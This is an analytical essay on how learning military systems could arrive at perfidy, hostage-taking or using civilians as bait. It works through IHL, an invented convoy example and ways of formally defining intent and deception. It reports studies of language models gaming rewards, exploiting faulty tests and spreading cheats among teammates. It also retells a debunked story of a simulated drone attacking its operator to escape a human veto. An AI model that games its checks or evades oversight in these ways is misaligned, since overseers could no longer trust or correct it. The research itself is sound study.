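# Building the bans on perfidy, hostage-taking and using civilians as bait into autonomous systems that learn their own tactics

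## The three bans and the machines they would govern

The law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law (IHL), governs conduct in war. It bans some weapons, such as poison gas, and it also bans some ways of fighting, whatever weapon is used. The banned ways of fighting include perfidy (roughly, pretending to have the law's protection in order to kill or capture an enemy), taking hostages, and using civilians as bait or shields.

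The people who drafted these three bans had human fighters in mind. A soldier who hides a gun under a red cross knows what the cross means, and an officer who seizes villagers to force a surrender knows what he hopes to gain. Software that learns its own tactics tries many courses of action, usually in simulation, and shifts towards those that score well. It may arrive at a forbidden act without anything that amounts to knowing the law, and its operators may not know what it is doing.

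Jonathan Kwik and Adriaan Wiese (2025), in the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?*, observe that older forms of misuse of protective emblems required human knowledge and at least tacit approval. As an example of the new form, they describe a program that defends a military computer network and is meant to keep the number of successful attacks low. The program can change how its network looks from outside, and its data show that attackers tend to leave alone the systems of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which assists victims of war. Kwik and Wiese argue that posing as the ICRC may simply be the program's best move. They reasoned this case out and do not report that it has happened. But it raises the practical problem of whether engineers can state the bans precisely enough to build them into such a system, and whether anyone can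 check the result.

### Weapons, methods and protected status

The main treaties are the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907, the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and the Additional Protocols of 1977. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) explains that many of their rules are also customary law, which grows out of the general practice of states and binds even governments that never joined the treaties. The United States, for instance, has not ratified Additional Protocol I, but the US Army course text *Treachery and Perfidy* lists the Protocol's rule on perfidy as one the country regards as customary law. The International Court of Justice held that the law covers all weapons, "those of the past, those of the present and those of the future", and Just Security's *Technology and the ICRC’s GC IV 2025 Commentary* quotes this passage in support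 of applying existing rules to new machines.

Lawyers distinguish between "means" and "methods" of warfare. No treaty authoritatively defines either term, but Demeyere and Ruys report a consensus that means are weapons and the systems that launch or deliver them, while methods are tactics, including how a party uses its weapons. The ICRC's online casebook lists perfidy, hostage-taking and taking advantage of the presence of civilians among the prohibited methods.

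A small armed drone is a lawful weapon in most circumstances. If its operator marks it with a red cross so that a patrol lets it come close, the breach lies entirely in the tactic. With conventional arms, soldiers choose the tactics for a weapon that engineers have built. A machine that learns tactics combines the two, which complicates the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires of new weapons and methods.

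All three bans also depend on protected status, a legal standing that forbids attack. Civilians have it except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Medical units have it too, as do fighters who have surrendered or are out of action because of wounds or sickness. Under Articles 18 and 19 of the Fourth Geneva Convention (1949), a civilian hospital keeps its protection unless it is used for acts harmful to the enemy and a warning to stop goes unheeded.

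Machines can have protected status too. The ICRC's 2025 commentary on the Fourth Convention finds no reason to exclude remotely controlled or autonomous ambulances from protection, provided they travel in convoy and are used only for medical transport. Just Security notes that uncrewed evacuation vehicles already operate in Ukraine. An autonomous weapon may therefore encounter a protected vehicle, or could be disguised as one.

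Soldiers and sensors in the field can detect only signs of legal status, such as an emblem on a roof, a white flag, raised hands or a man lying still. Under Article 18, states are therefore to make hospital emblems clearly visible to enemy forces, as far as military considerations permit. Because an enemy acts on these signs, they are both useful and open to abuse.

### The three bans

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy, which means winning his confidence that the law requires protection, with intent to betray that confidence. Typical cases are feigning surrender, feigning a wound and posing as a civilian. Ruses such as camouflage or a dummy vehicle remain lawful because they mislead the enemy without exploiting his respect for the law. According to *Treachery and Perfidy*, the ICRC could not win support for an absolute ban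 when states negotiated the Protocol, so Article 37 covers only perfidy that results in death, injury or capture. Article 38 forbids improper use of the red cross and other recognised emblems, and Article 39 restricts the use of neutral and enemy flags and uniforms. The emblem rule is stricter than the perfidy rule in a way that matters for machines, because a breach, as Kwik and Wiese read it, requires neither an intent to deceive nor a successful deception. The ban on perfidy applies in civil wars as well as wars between states, as *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* notes, citing Rule 65 of the ICRC's study of customary law.

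The ban on taking hostages is the shortest of the three. Article 34 of the Fourth Geneva Convention reads in full, "The taking of hostages is prohibited." Common Article 3, so called because it appears in the same words in all four Geneva Conventions, extends the ban to conflicts within one country. It protects everyone who takes no active part in the hostilities, including fighters who have laid down their arms, "at any time and in any place whatsoever". The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law classes hostage-taking as a war crime in both kinds of conflict. Neither article defines a hostage, so lawyers usually turn to a separate convention of 1979, whose definition requires both a detained person and a threat meant to coerce someone else.

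No single rule covers the use of civilians as bait or shields. The main rule, Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, forbids parties to use the presence or movements of civilians to shield military objectives from attack, or to favour or impede military operations. Article 28 of the Fourth Geneva Convention is older and narrower, and forbids using a protected person's presence to make a place immune from military operations. Neither article mentions bait, but the broad wording of Article 51 seems to cover a commander who leaves civilians in the open because enemy soldiers will come to help them, and then ambushes the soldiers, since he is using the civilians' presence to favour a military operation. A rule that only forbade using civilians to gain immunity would miss this case, because bait is meant to draw the enemy in rather than keep its fire away.

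### Why belligerents accepted the bans

Deception takes few resources and often works, but Kwik and Wiese describe a long-term reason for armies to give some of it up. If every wounded man may be an attacker and every ambulance a troop carrier, each side has to treat everyone as a potential cheat, and all sides end up worse off. *Treachery and Perfidy* applies the same reasoning to the individual soldier, who finds it hard to respect protected persons once he suspects the enemy of abusing the protection. A false surrender therefore mostly harms people who had no part in it, above all the next soldiers who try to surrender honestly.

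Sean Watts, in *Law-of-War Perfidy*, goes further and treats the law as a means of communication between enemies, which they can use only if they keep a minimum of good faith. He thinks the modern ban is too narrow for this purpose. In his view, states gained clarity, and perhaps easier prosecutions, by tying perfidy to a short list of acts and results, but lost much of the older duty to fight in good faith. The narrow rule is easier to write into software, but if Watts is right, it also leaves more treachery outside the ban.

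The argument from trust fits perfidy best. It also fits shielding fairly well, since a shield works only against an enemy who is reluctant to kill civilians, and each use puts the enemy at a disadvantage for that reluctance. It fits hostage-taking less well, because the wrong lies mainly in what the captor does to the captive. A fighter may be slower to surrender to people who bargain with their prisoners' lives, but common Article 3 places the ban beside those on murder, torture and humiliating treatment, under a general duty of humane treatment.

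### Learning systems

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. For example, the makers of a robot vacuum cleaner might give it a point for every square metre of floor it cleans and deduct a point for every minute it runs. At first the cleaner moves more or less at random. After each run, an algorithm adjusts the software to make moves that led to a high score more likely. After some thousands of runs, the cleaner follows an efficient route that no engineer designed. The points are called the reward, and the learned rule that selects a move in each situation is called the policy. A policy π assigns an action a to each situation s (or a probability to each possible action), and training searches for the π with the highest expected total reward, E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T], where r_t is the reward at step t and T is the last step of the run.

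This sum omits anything the reward leaves out. If the cleaner finishes sooner by shoving chairs out of its way, and its makers awarded no points for leaving chairs alone, training will favour shoving. The sum also omits anything that happens after step T, so if a chair leg cracks on Monday and breaks on Friday, after the last step, the break does not lower the total.

The cut-off at T is a serious problem for the bans on treachery, because the damage that perfidy does to trust falls mostly on later battles and on other people. A score for one simulated engagement leaves out that damage unless a designer adds a penalty for it. Kwik and Wiese worry that an artificial system might follow human reasoning about deception only as far as the immediate gain, and a reward that ends at T counts nothing later.

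An autonomous weapon system does not have to learn. Boulanin and colleagues define it as a weapon that, once activated, finds and selects targets and uses force against them without human intervention, though they note that states have not agreed on a common definition. The systems they described in 2021 used target profiles that people had programmed in advance. The person who activated one would not necessarily know which target it would strike, or where or when, but people had still chosen the method. Learned tactics add uncertainty about how the system will fight, and all three bans restrict methods of fighting.

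It helps to keep three kinds of learning system apart, because they can reach different forbidden acts.

A learned controller for one vehicle selects steering, speed and sensor direction, and in an armed vehicle perhaps the moment to fire. It makes small, fast choices and may have no internal category for "civilian". It could still learn behaviour that looks like shielding. If simulated enemies hold their fire near houses and the vehicle is rewarded for surviving, training will favour positions near houses.

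A planner that directs many platforms works at a higher level, assigning one drone to scout, two to wait and four to strike. Because it positions several platforms at once, it can produce a lure, in which one element draws the enemy to a spot the others cover. This is an ordinary ruse if the lure is a dummy vehicle but legally different if it is a group of refugees, even though the plan itself, a list of positions and times, may look almost identical.

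A language-model planner uses a program trained on very large amounts of text and drafts its plans in words. It need not learn tactics by trial and error in a simulator, because it can draw on what people have written, including a great deal about sieges, false surrenders and hostages. Hostage-taking is much easier to imagine in a written plan than from a steering controller, because it requires a threat that somebody understands. The opening puzzle also changes somewhat. A steering controller plainly does not know the law, but a language model can recite Article 37 on request, and it is harder to say whether that counts as knowing the law or has any effect on the plans it drafts.

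Learned components are already in military use. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 systems from public data for 2019 to 2024 and marks 14 as deployed. These include the Lancet, a Russian drone that crashes into its target and reportedly uses AI to find it, and Hivemind, software from the American company Shield AI that can coordinate drone swarms. The paper lists two language models for military staff as demonstrated only: Defense Llama, a command and targeting tool from the American company Scale AI, and the Chinese military's ChatBIT. The count probably overstates how many systems use learned components, since a documented uncrewed capability was enough to qualify.

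None of the 26 entries describes a system that freely devises its own tactics. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also criticise an influential definition of autonomous weapons that requires a system to expand its capabilities beyond human expectations without human intervention, because it would exclude most systems now deployed or soon to be. Few military systems were therefore publicly known to invent tactics at that time. This is weaker evidence about late 2026, because the data end in 2024 and armed forces seldom publish what their planning software has learned. Such systems may be closest to practical use in cyber defence. Kwik and Wiese write that goal-driven agents in this field can already deploy decoys against attackers, even if their designers did not program the deception. Such a decoy is a lawful ruse as long as it imitates nothing that the law protects.

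## How a learning system arrives at a forbidden tactic

The difference between a lawful decoy and an unlawful one can be small, since the same program can imitate either another military server or a hospital's. A system tends to learn the unlawful tactic in training when it has the means to carry it out, its opponent respects legal protection, and the harm is left out of the score.

The forbidden tactics a system can use depend on the actions engineers give it. A truck that cannot change its markings cannot fake a red cross, but it can still park beside a clinic. A language-model planner has the widest range because it can propose anything it can describe. In practice, the people or machines that carry out its plans set the limit.

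The opponent in training is usually a simulation that somebody wrote or trained. If it shoots at everything, displaying a red cross gives no protection and training will not favour it. If the programmers want a realistic, law-abiding enemy that spares ambulances, displaying a red cross becomes useful. Modelling one side's lawful conduct faithfully therefore rewards the other side for abusing it. Training can also reward hostage-taking if the opponent will give something up for a captive's life, and the use of civilians as bait if it will come to the aid of civilians in danger, whether or not it respects the law.

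The score omits the harm almost by default, because designers can only score harms they have thought of.

### An invented example: the convoy

The following case and its numbers are invented. A supply convoy must cross a road that the enemy watches, and a planner that learns by trial and error has three options. It can send the trucks in the open, send them while dummy trucks draw attention elsewhere, or send them marked with red crosses. The planner gets one point if the convoy arrives and nothing if it does not, so its expected score equals the probability that the convoy arrives.

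| Option | Success if the enemy honours medical markings | Success if the enemy ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| Open road | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Lawful decoys | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| False medical markings | 0.90 | 0.40 |

Suppose the simulated enemy always honours the markings, and the planner at first picks each option a third of the time. Its average score is then about 0.63. Many learning algorithms make an option more likely if it beats the current average and less likely if it falls short. The algorithm adjusts its preference for option a in proportion to π(a) × (Q(a) − V), where π(a) is the probability of choosing a, Q(a) is its average score and V is the average over all options. The false markings score 0.27 above the average, the open road 0.23 below it and the decoys 0.03 below it.

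So training makes the planner less likely to choose the lawful decoys from the start, even though they are much better than the open road. As the planner picks the false markings more often, the average rises and the decoys fall further below it. Once it picks the markings 70% of the time, the decoys 20% and the open road 10%, the average is 0.79 and the decoys are 0.19 below it. In the end the planner chooses the false markings nearly every time. The calculation has no term for what a red cross means, and the algorithm would do exactly the same if the false markings were replaced by a faster road.

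Legally, a convoy that only uses the emblem to get through has misused it but has not committed perfidy. If soldiers in the trucks open fire while still disguised and kill someone, the act is also perfidy.

Sooner or later the enemy will stop a marked truck and find ammunition in it. Let h be the share of encounters in which the enemy still honours the markings. The success rate under false markings is then 0.90h + 0.40(1 − h), or 0.40 + 0.50h. False markings do worse than the lawful decoys when h reaches zero, but they remain the best option as long as h is above 0.4. A planner that kept learning would therefore continue to use false red crosses until the enemy was firing on marked vehicles in six encounters out of ten.

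Real ambulances use the same road. If they face the same odds as the painted trucks, 90 of every 100 arrive while the enemy trusts the emblem, 60 arrive at the point where painting the trucks no longer helps them get through, and 40 arrive when all trust has gone. Lost ambulances do not lower the planner's score, which counts only supply trucks. In training against a simulated enemy with h fixed at 1, even the planner's own success rate would not fall. A designer who had thought of the tactic could subtract points for false markings or remove the option.

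### Posing as the Red Cross on a network

The network defender that Kwik and Wiese imagined in December 2025 is in the same position as the convoy planner, provided that its attackers obey the law. It could find the ICRC disguise through its records of past attacks, even if it only processes numbers. If it can use text, it could also find the disguise by reading some of the many web pages that explain the ICRC's protected status.

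The decoys that such programs deploy can include a fake system that looks like another organisation's over the network. Once a program has this option, Kwik and Wiese call its choice of the disguise "mathematically straightforward".

The argument is not based on any observed case. *Can AI independently decide to commit wartime treachery?* (2025), a summary from the Asser Institute, where Kwik works, uses the word "theorise" for the argument but also presents the scenario as a logical outcome of how current AI learns.

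Network defenders trained in simulators meet some of the conditions. Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, analysed two defenders from CAGE Challenge 2, a contest in which each entry defends a small simulated network. Every turn, the defender loses points for each computer to which the attacker has privileged access. It also loses points for restoring a computer to a clean state, since this interrupts work there. The score counts only damage to the defended network, so harming anyone outside it does not lower the defender's score.

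The defender can deploy seven kinds of decoy service, and an entry called Mindrake came to rely on them. Decoys blocked up to 94% of the intrusions that would have given the attacker privileged access directly. A learning defender will evidently take up deception when deception is rewarded. But the organisers had supplied the decoys, and the attackers followed fixed scripts. One active attacker knew the layout of the network in advance and the other had to search for it. As Claypoole and colleagues describe them, neither script makes the attacker avoid a computer because of who appears to own it, so displaying a red cross would not have helped the defender.

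The analysis also gives a reason to doubt that a program will find the best move. About 56% of the winning entry's actions were attempts to remove an intruder, but only 0.26% of its actions were removals aimed at a computer where they could work. Training finds behaviour that scores well, which may be far from the best behaviour available. Even if posing as the ICRC were the optimal defence, a given program might learn a less effective but lawful one.

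### Tactics that nobody programmed

Learning systems have found tactics that surprised their makers. In 2019 researchers at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among walls, movable boxes and ramps (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*). After a preparation phase, the hiders gained one point at each step if all of them were out of sight and lost one if a seeker saw any of them. The seekers received the opposite score. Agents also lost ten points for straying too far from the play area. They received no points for touching a box or a ramp.

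After about 25 million games of hide-and-seek, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. Another 75 million games later, the seekers had learned to climb in over ramps, and 10 million after that, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the area and locking them there. Baker and colleagues expected no further strategies to emerge. But by 380 million games, the seekers were climbing from a locked ramp onto a box and riding the box across the floor to the shelter. This worked only because the simulator let an agent push itself along even when it wasn't standing on the ground. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built.

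Box-riding shows that a system's tactics may be hard to predict from the score used to train it, and that a tactic may appear late in training. An engineer who stopped watching after 300 million games would never have seen a seeker ride a box. Riding a box broke no rule of the game, so the seekers were not cheating.

Hide-and-seek also suggests what would happen to the invented convoy if both sides learned. An enemy scored only on trucks destroyed would lose points by sparing marked vehicles, so it would learn to fire on them. False markings would then stop protecting the trucks, but training would have produced a policy that shoots at ambulances. In hide-and-seek, a single learned policy controlled both teams. A military system trained that way would enter service with the enemy's learned behavior as well as its own.

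The AlphaDogfight trials of August 2020 came closer to real combat. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, had eight companies' programs fly simulated F-16 fighters against one another. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports that the winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0. A Heron engineer quoted in Aviation Today (2020) said his team had used only reinforcement learning.

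According to the Center for Public Integrity, the program won by turning straight towards its opponent, firing its gun head-on and veering away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. In training contests, American pilots normally may not face each other directly or come closer than 500 feet. The limit prevents accidents and also reflects a danger in combat, where a pilot who destroys an enemy at very short range may fly into the debris.

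Here a learning system relied on a tactic that human safety rules for training exclude. The contest did not apply those rules, so the example shows only that a program will use whatever its contest permits. Part of the success may also have depended on the simulation itself. The Next Web (2020) quoted Colonel Dan Javorsek, the DARPA official who ran the competition, as saying that the program could have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact".

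The military dealt with the danger once it was known. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, later tests with a real aircraft moved to live flight only after simulations had shown the engagements to be routinely safe. It helped that an aircraft can measure its distance from another aircraft, whereas a safeguard against perfidy would have no instrument to measure how much an enemy still trusts a red cross.

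### Language models that break the rules of a task

Heron's program had no access to the pilots' rules. The recent evidence is more troubling because current language models can read the rules they break.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, hid opportunities to cheat in 21 text games and automatically recorded which models used them. In a word puzzle, the answer might be in a hidden file, or the game's code might contain an exploitable bug. In some two-player games, a model could read its opponent's private instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw. The researchers tested twelve models in sessions of three games. On average, the models cheated in 17% of sessions, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

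Most models cheated more as the games became harder. In a separate test, three models played ten word puzzles in a row and remembered the earlier ones. They often needed several games to find the hidden answer, but a model that had used it once almost always used it again. An explicit ban on hacking reduced cheating in all five models that Roth and colleagues tested this way, but did not end it. The researchers planted every opportunity to cheat, so these figures measure how often a model takes such an opportunity but not how often one exists outside the laboratory.

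Reinforcement learning itself seems to strengthen a model's habit of scoring well in unintended ways. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models, each a model before and after training that used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The models were given eight tasks that offered an unintended way to score well. In one, a sales assistant short of its quota could record sales that did not qualify.

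In every pair, the later model used the unintended method more often, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. The training had included mathematics and coding problems, and the increase was much larger in coding tasks (301% on average) than in the others (43%). Some of the increase probably reflects greater skill, because the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough into a task to cheat. That explanation offers little reassurance about a military planning system, because its developers will want it to have that skill.

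*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that a stated score can outweigh a stated rule. Its agents had to write code that was checked by several tests, one of which was faulty and failed correct code. Their instructions forbade them to write code that merely satisfied the faulty test. An agent could follow this rule by submitting correct code and failing, or by reporting the fault. Of the agents that worked alone, all running GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% broke the rule.

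Vaid then added a sentence to the instructions of lone agents, saying that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. Of these agents, 30 of 68 broke the rule, compared with 4 of 68 in a group of agents that worked in teams and did not get the sentence. The ban still applied to all the agents. The added sentence changed only the information the agents had about how the checker would judge their work.

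Cheating also spread. When a team's shared record showed that the checker had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. These were programming tasks, and a swarm of armed drones may behave quite differently. But if platforms share a record of what has worked, the others could quickly adopt a tactic that one of them discovers.

Some models resist cheating. In all 84 of Vaid's trials, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test, although it could see a cheat that would have been accepted. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), exploit rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Training a capable model therefore does not always produce rule-breaking. But good behaviour in one setting is weak evidence of good behaviour in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the successor to Claude Sonnet 4.5, exploited planted bugs in 36%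 of the relevant sessions in the text games.

None of these tasks involved a protected person. Two war games are closer to the subject, but neither recorded a learned violation of the three bans. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three language models played opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis and, without being prompted to, signalled intentions they did not follow, but misleading an enemy about one's plans is a lawful ruse.

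*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulated conflicts in which language models governed six countries for 14 turns. The models chose their moves from a list of 30, five of which were strikes on purely civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. At least one such strike occurred in 16.7% of runs with Gemini 2.5, about a third with GPT-4o and 66.7% with Llama 3.1.

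The percentages make the behaviour sound more common than it was. Each country could make three moves a turn, for a maximum of 252 moves in a run. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per run, or roughly one move in 70 if the countries used their full allowance. Drinkall also points out that half the moves on the list were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression. Newer models have since replaced all three models. The results show that a model may choose a plainly unlawful act when offered one, but they do not show a model inventing one.

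### The drone that "killed its operator"

The best-known story of a military AI that turned to a forbidden act is false. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone test at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference. In PolitiFact's retelling of his account, the drone's task was to destroy missile sites, and a human operator gave the final order. Because its training had favoured destroying the sites, the drone attacked the operator when he refused permission. After further training not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that relayed the refusals.

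No such test took place. On 2 June the Society added a notice that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and had been describing a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes his clarification: "We've never run that experiment". Like the invented convoy, his story is hypothetical. It illustrates how a score that omits a harm could lead to that harm, and how a ban on one act might push a system towards the next best one, but it is not evidence that either has happened.

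No fielded system is publicly known to have discovered perfidy by itself. Such a case would be hard to recognise from outside, because a false emblem looks the same whether an officer ordered it or a program learned to use it, and only the operator's records could show which had happened.

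## Stating the ban on perfidy so that a machine can be held to it

To stop the convoy planner from painting red crosses on its trucks, a designer needs proxies, which are measurable conditions that stand in for legal concepts the program cannot observe directly. The instruction "Commit no perfidy" would be useless because the program cannot check whether it is obeying.

### The elements of perfidy

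The ban in Article 37 has four elements: an act that invites an enemy's confidence, confidence specifically in legal protection, intent to betray that confidence, and a resulting death, injury or capture. According to *Perfidy and ruses of war*, a guide from CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre linked to NATO, all four must be present.

The first element excludes cases in which the enemy merely fails to look closely. In *Emerging Technology and Perfidy in Armed Conflict* (2015), the Australian military lawyers Henderson, den Dulk and Lewis consider an underwater drone shaped like a fish. A ship's crew may leave it alone because a fish seems to pose no threat. The lawyers think this is closer to camouflage than to perfidy.

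The second element, that the protection must come from the law of armed conflict itself, separates perfidy from most other lies. A belief based on morality or another body of law does not count. Writers sometimes overlook this. Akkuş (2025), in *Deepfakes and the Geneva Conventions*, argues that a faked video of a commander giving false orders could amount to perfidy if it leads to the death or capture of the troops. But troops who follow such orders do so because they trust their commander, and the orders have nothing to do with legal protection. Article 37 lists misinformation among the lawful ruses, and the video seems to fall into that category. Another of Akkuş's examples, a faked surrender that makes the enemy cease fire before an attack, does fit the definition.

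The third element, intent to betray, is unclear even when the deceiver is human. Henderson and colleagues note that the law does not settle whether to judge this intent by what the deceiver had in mind or by an objective standard.

Under the fourth element, the ban depends on the result of the deception. If saboteurs use a false red cross to blow up an empty bridge, they misuse the emblem but do not breach Article 37, which does not cover damage to property. Lawyers disagree about whether a failed attempt breaches the article, and about whether the ban on perfidious capture is customary law. The ICRC holds that the ban on capture is customary, but the United States denies this.

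The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, is narrower than the Protocol because it makes treacherous killing or wounding a war crime but not treacherous capture. The accompanying Elements of Crimes require the perpetrator to have invited the confidence or belief of "one or more persons", a phrase that matters when the deceived party is a computer. In its guide to the crime, the Case Matrix Network reports no international case law, so engineers cannot look up how international judges have applied these words.

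Perfidy can deceive one person and harm another. The Tallinn Manual, an influential but non-binding study of how international law applies to cyber operations, gives the example of an e-mail that falsely offers surrender at a certain place. The enemy sends a unit to accept the surrender, and the side that wrote the e-mail ambushes the unit. This is perfidy even if nobody in the unit knew about the e-mail, because the e-mail deceived whoever sent them there.

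### Why the emblem rule is easier to encode

A breach of Article 38, on protective emblems, requires only the first of these elements. In *Perfidy in Cyberspace*, Price (2020), a US Marine Corps lawyer, illustrates the difference with a small party that carries a flag of truce solely to delay the enemy. Nobody dies, so the party does not breach the ban on perfidy, but it has still misused the flag. A programmer can turn Article 38 into a check on the system's output that no vehicle displays an emblem it is not entitled to use.

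The check works well for markings painted on a truck but less well for messages and data on a network. The Tallinn Manual's experts could not agree whether sending an e-mail from a false "@icrc.org" address breaks the rule if the message does not show the emblem. Kwik and Wiese raise the same doubt about internet addresses and metadata. Price would extend the rule to any sign of protected status that appears authoritative, and a programmer could adopt that wider version without waiting for states to agree.

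Other false identities need separate entries. Kwik and Wiese think a purely defensive program may disguise its network as a civilian one, since the law forbids feigning civilian status mainly when it is a way to kill, injure or capture. The rule on enemy insignia is less clear. A narrow reading forbids their use only in support of an attack, while a broader one also forbids using them to shield military operations. The network defender imagined earlier could therefore pose as a bakery but not as the ICRC, and could pose as the enemy only on the narrow reading.

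### What a machine can observe

A vehicle's computer can record almost all of its own part in a deception, because it controls the vehicle's transmitter, lights and movements, but it cannot observe what the enemy believes. It may detect that the enemy has held fire, but the enemy could have respected a red cross, overlooked the vehicle or run out of ammunition.

The fourth element, the result, can at least sometimes be observed, but a rule that applies only after someone has died cannot prevent that death. A designer therefore has to drop this element and forbid the plan in advance. This makes the machine's rule wider than Article 37, so it will also exclude some deceptions that the article allows, such as feigning a wound only to escape.

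That leaves the enemy's belief and the deceiver's intent. Computer scientists have tried to define both in terms of behaviour, so that nobody has to know what the enemy or the deceiver is thinking.

### Defining intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from a simple idea. Roughly, someone who performs an action intends an outcome if he would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refine this idea and apply it to learning systems. For a single outcome O, their definition comes down to two conditions. A system that follows policy π intends to cause O if there is an alternative policy π′ such that

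E[U(π)] > E[U(π′)], and

E[U(π)] ≤ E[U(π′), with O fixed as it would be under π].

U is the system's score and E is its expected value. In words, the system has a higher expected score with π than with the alternative, but the alternative would score at least as well if the outcome happened anyway. The full definition also covers several outcomes at once and outcomes that a system intends only in some circumstances.

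In the invented convoy example, let π be the false medical markings, which score 0.90 against an enemy that honours them, and π′ the open road, which scores 0.40. Let O be the enemy holding its fire. Suppose that unmarked trucks would also get through 90% of the time if the enemy held its fire. The markings then score higher than the open road, but both options score 0.90 once O is fixed. By this definition, the planner uses the markings intending to make the enemy hold its fire.

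By the same calculation, the harm to real ambulances is a side effect. If the enemy were certain to lose trust in the red cross anyway, the open road would still score 0.40, so by this test the planner does not intend that loss. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) warns that a narrow definition of intent can excuse unacceptable outcomes in this way. Criminal law has a second category, oblique intent, for side effects that the actor knows to be virtually certain. The standard example is a man who blows up an aircraft for the insurance money without particularly wishing to kill the passengers.

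Perfidy does not usually need the second category, because the plan works through the enemy's misplaced trust. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, points out that the law treats a necessary means as directly intended. He cites an English case in which a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The court found that the man had intended to corrupt an official, whatever his further aim.

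Ashton's own definition fits learned tactics less easily because it requires the system to foresee the result of its action, and some reinforcement learners never explicitly predict results. The convoy planner, for example, only adjusts its preference for each option according to past scores. Ashton mentions a similar difficulty in finance, where "spoofing" means placing orders with the intent to cancel them and so mislead the market. The orders look ordinary, so if nobody can establish an algorithm's intent, it is hard to say that an offence has taken place.

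Ward and colleagues avoid the problem with a test that needs no access to a system's predictions or goals. The tester guarantees the outcome and watches whether the system's behaviour changes. They apply it to software that had learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When experimenters put the coin in front of the player, the software ignored it and ran to the end as before. Getting the coin was therefore not, on its own, the reason for its behaviour. A version trained with coins in many places changed course, so it passed the test for intending to get the coin.

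For the convoy, a tester could simulate an enemy that never fires, retrain the planner, and see whether it still paints the trucks. But the planner would then score 0.90 whether or not it painted them, so it might keep painting just because its earlier training favored it. A small scoring penalty for painting would break the tie.

The test can also detect intentions that a system does not have. GPT-4 translated a French text about making an explosive, but refused once the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him. More likely, the added sentence drew attention to the danger. Testers of a military planner would face the same problem whenever a change to the simulation altered more than the outcome they meant to fix in advance.

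An engineer's choice of which alternative plans to compare can also affect the finding about what a machine intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both to earn the money and to impress her if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay.

### Defining deception

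*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a definition of deception based on structural causal games, which are diagrams of how each player's decisions affect the others. A player believes a statement if it acts as though the statement were true and would act differently if it learned that the statement was false. Player S deceives player T about a statement if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the statement, and S does not believe it.

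Their example is a small war game. A force is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and its opponent wants to attack only if it is weak. The force gets two points for avoiding attack, and one point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak. The opponent sees whether the force defends or retreats before deciding, and attacks only if it retreats. A weak force therefore gets one point for retreating and two for defending. If the opponent were certain not to attack, the weak force would retreat and get three points. So it defends in order to prevent the attack, which counts as deception under the definition.

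In law this is an ordinary ruse, because armies may pretend to be strong. A machine that had to avoid all deception in this sense would have to give up bluffing, camouflage and dummy tanks. To get closer to Article 37, the designer must make the statement in the definition "the law protects this force" and add the attack that betrays that belief, since deception alone is not perfidy.

Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks for deception by working through every possible situation in a game. This is easy with two types of force and two actions, but they warn that it may not be feasible in larger, more realistic problems.

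### Three proxies and four cases

As a first proxy, a designer could give the machine a list of signals that it must never use falsely. A second proxy tests whether the machine leads the opponent to believe that "the law protects this", using the definition of belief above. The third reruns a plan that works against a law-abiding opponent, this time against one that ignores legal protection. If the plan does worse, its success depended partly on the opponent's respect for the law.

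The table applies the proxies to four cases. The dummy tank draws fire, so that the enemy reveals its position and comes under attack. In the other cases, the deceiver gets close and then kills soldiers. A human operator reads the false transponder (a radio device that identifies a vehicle), while the classifier controls a weapon without human involvement.

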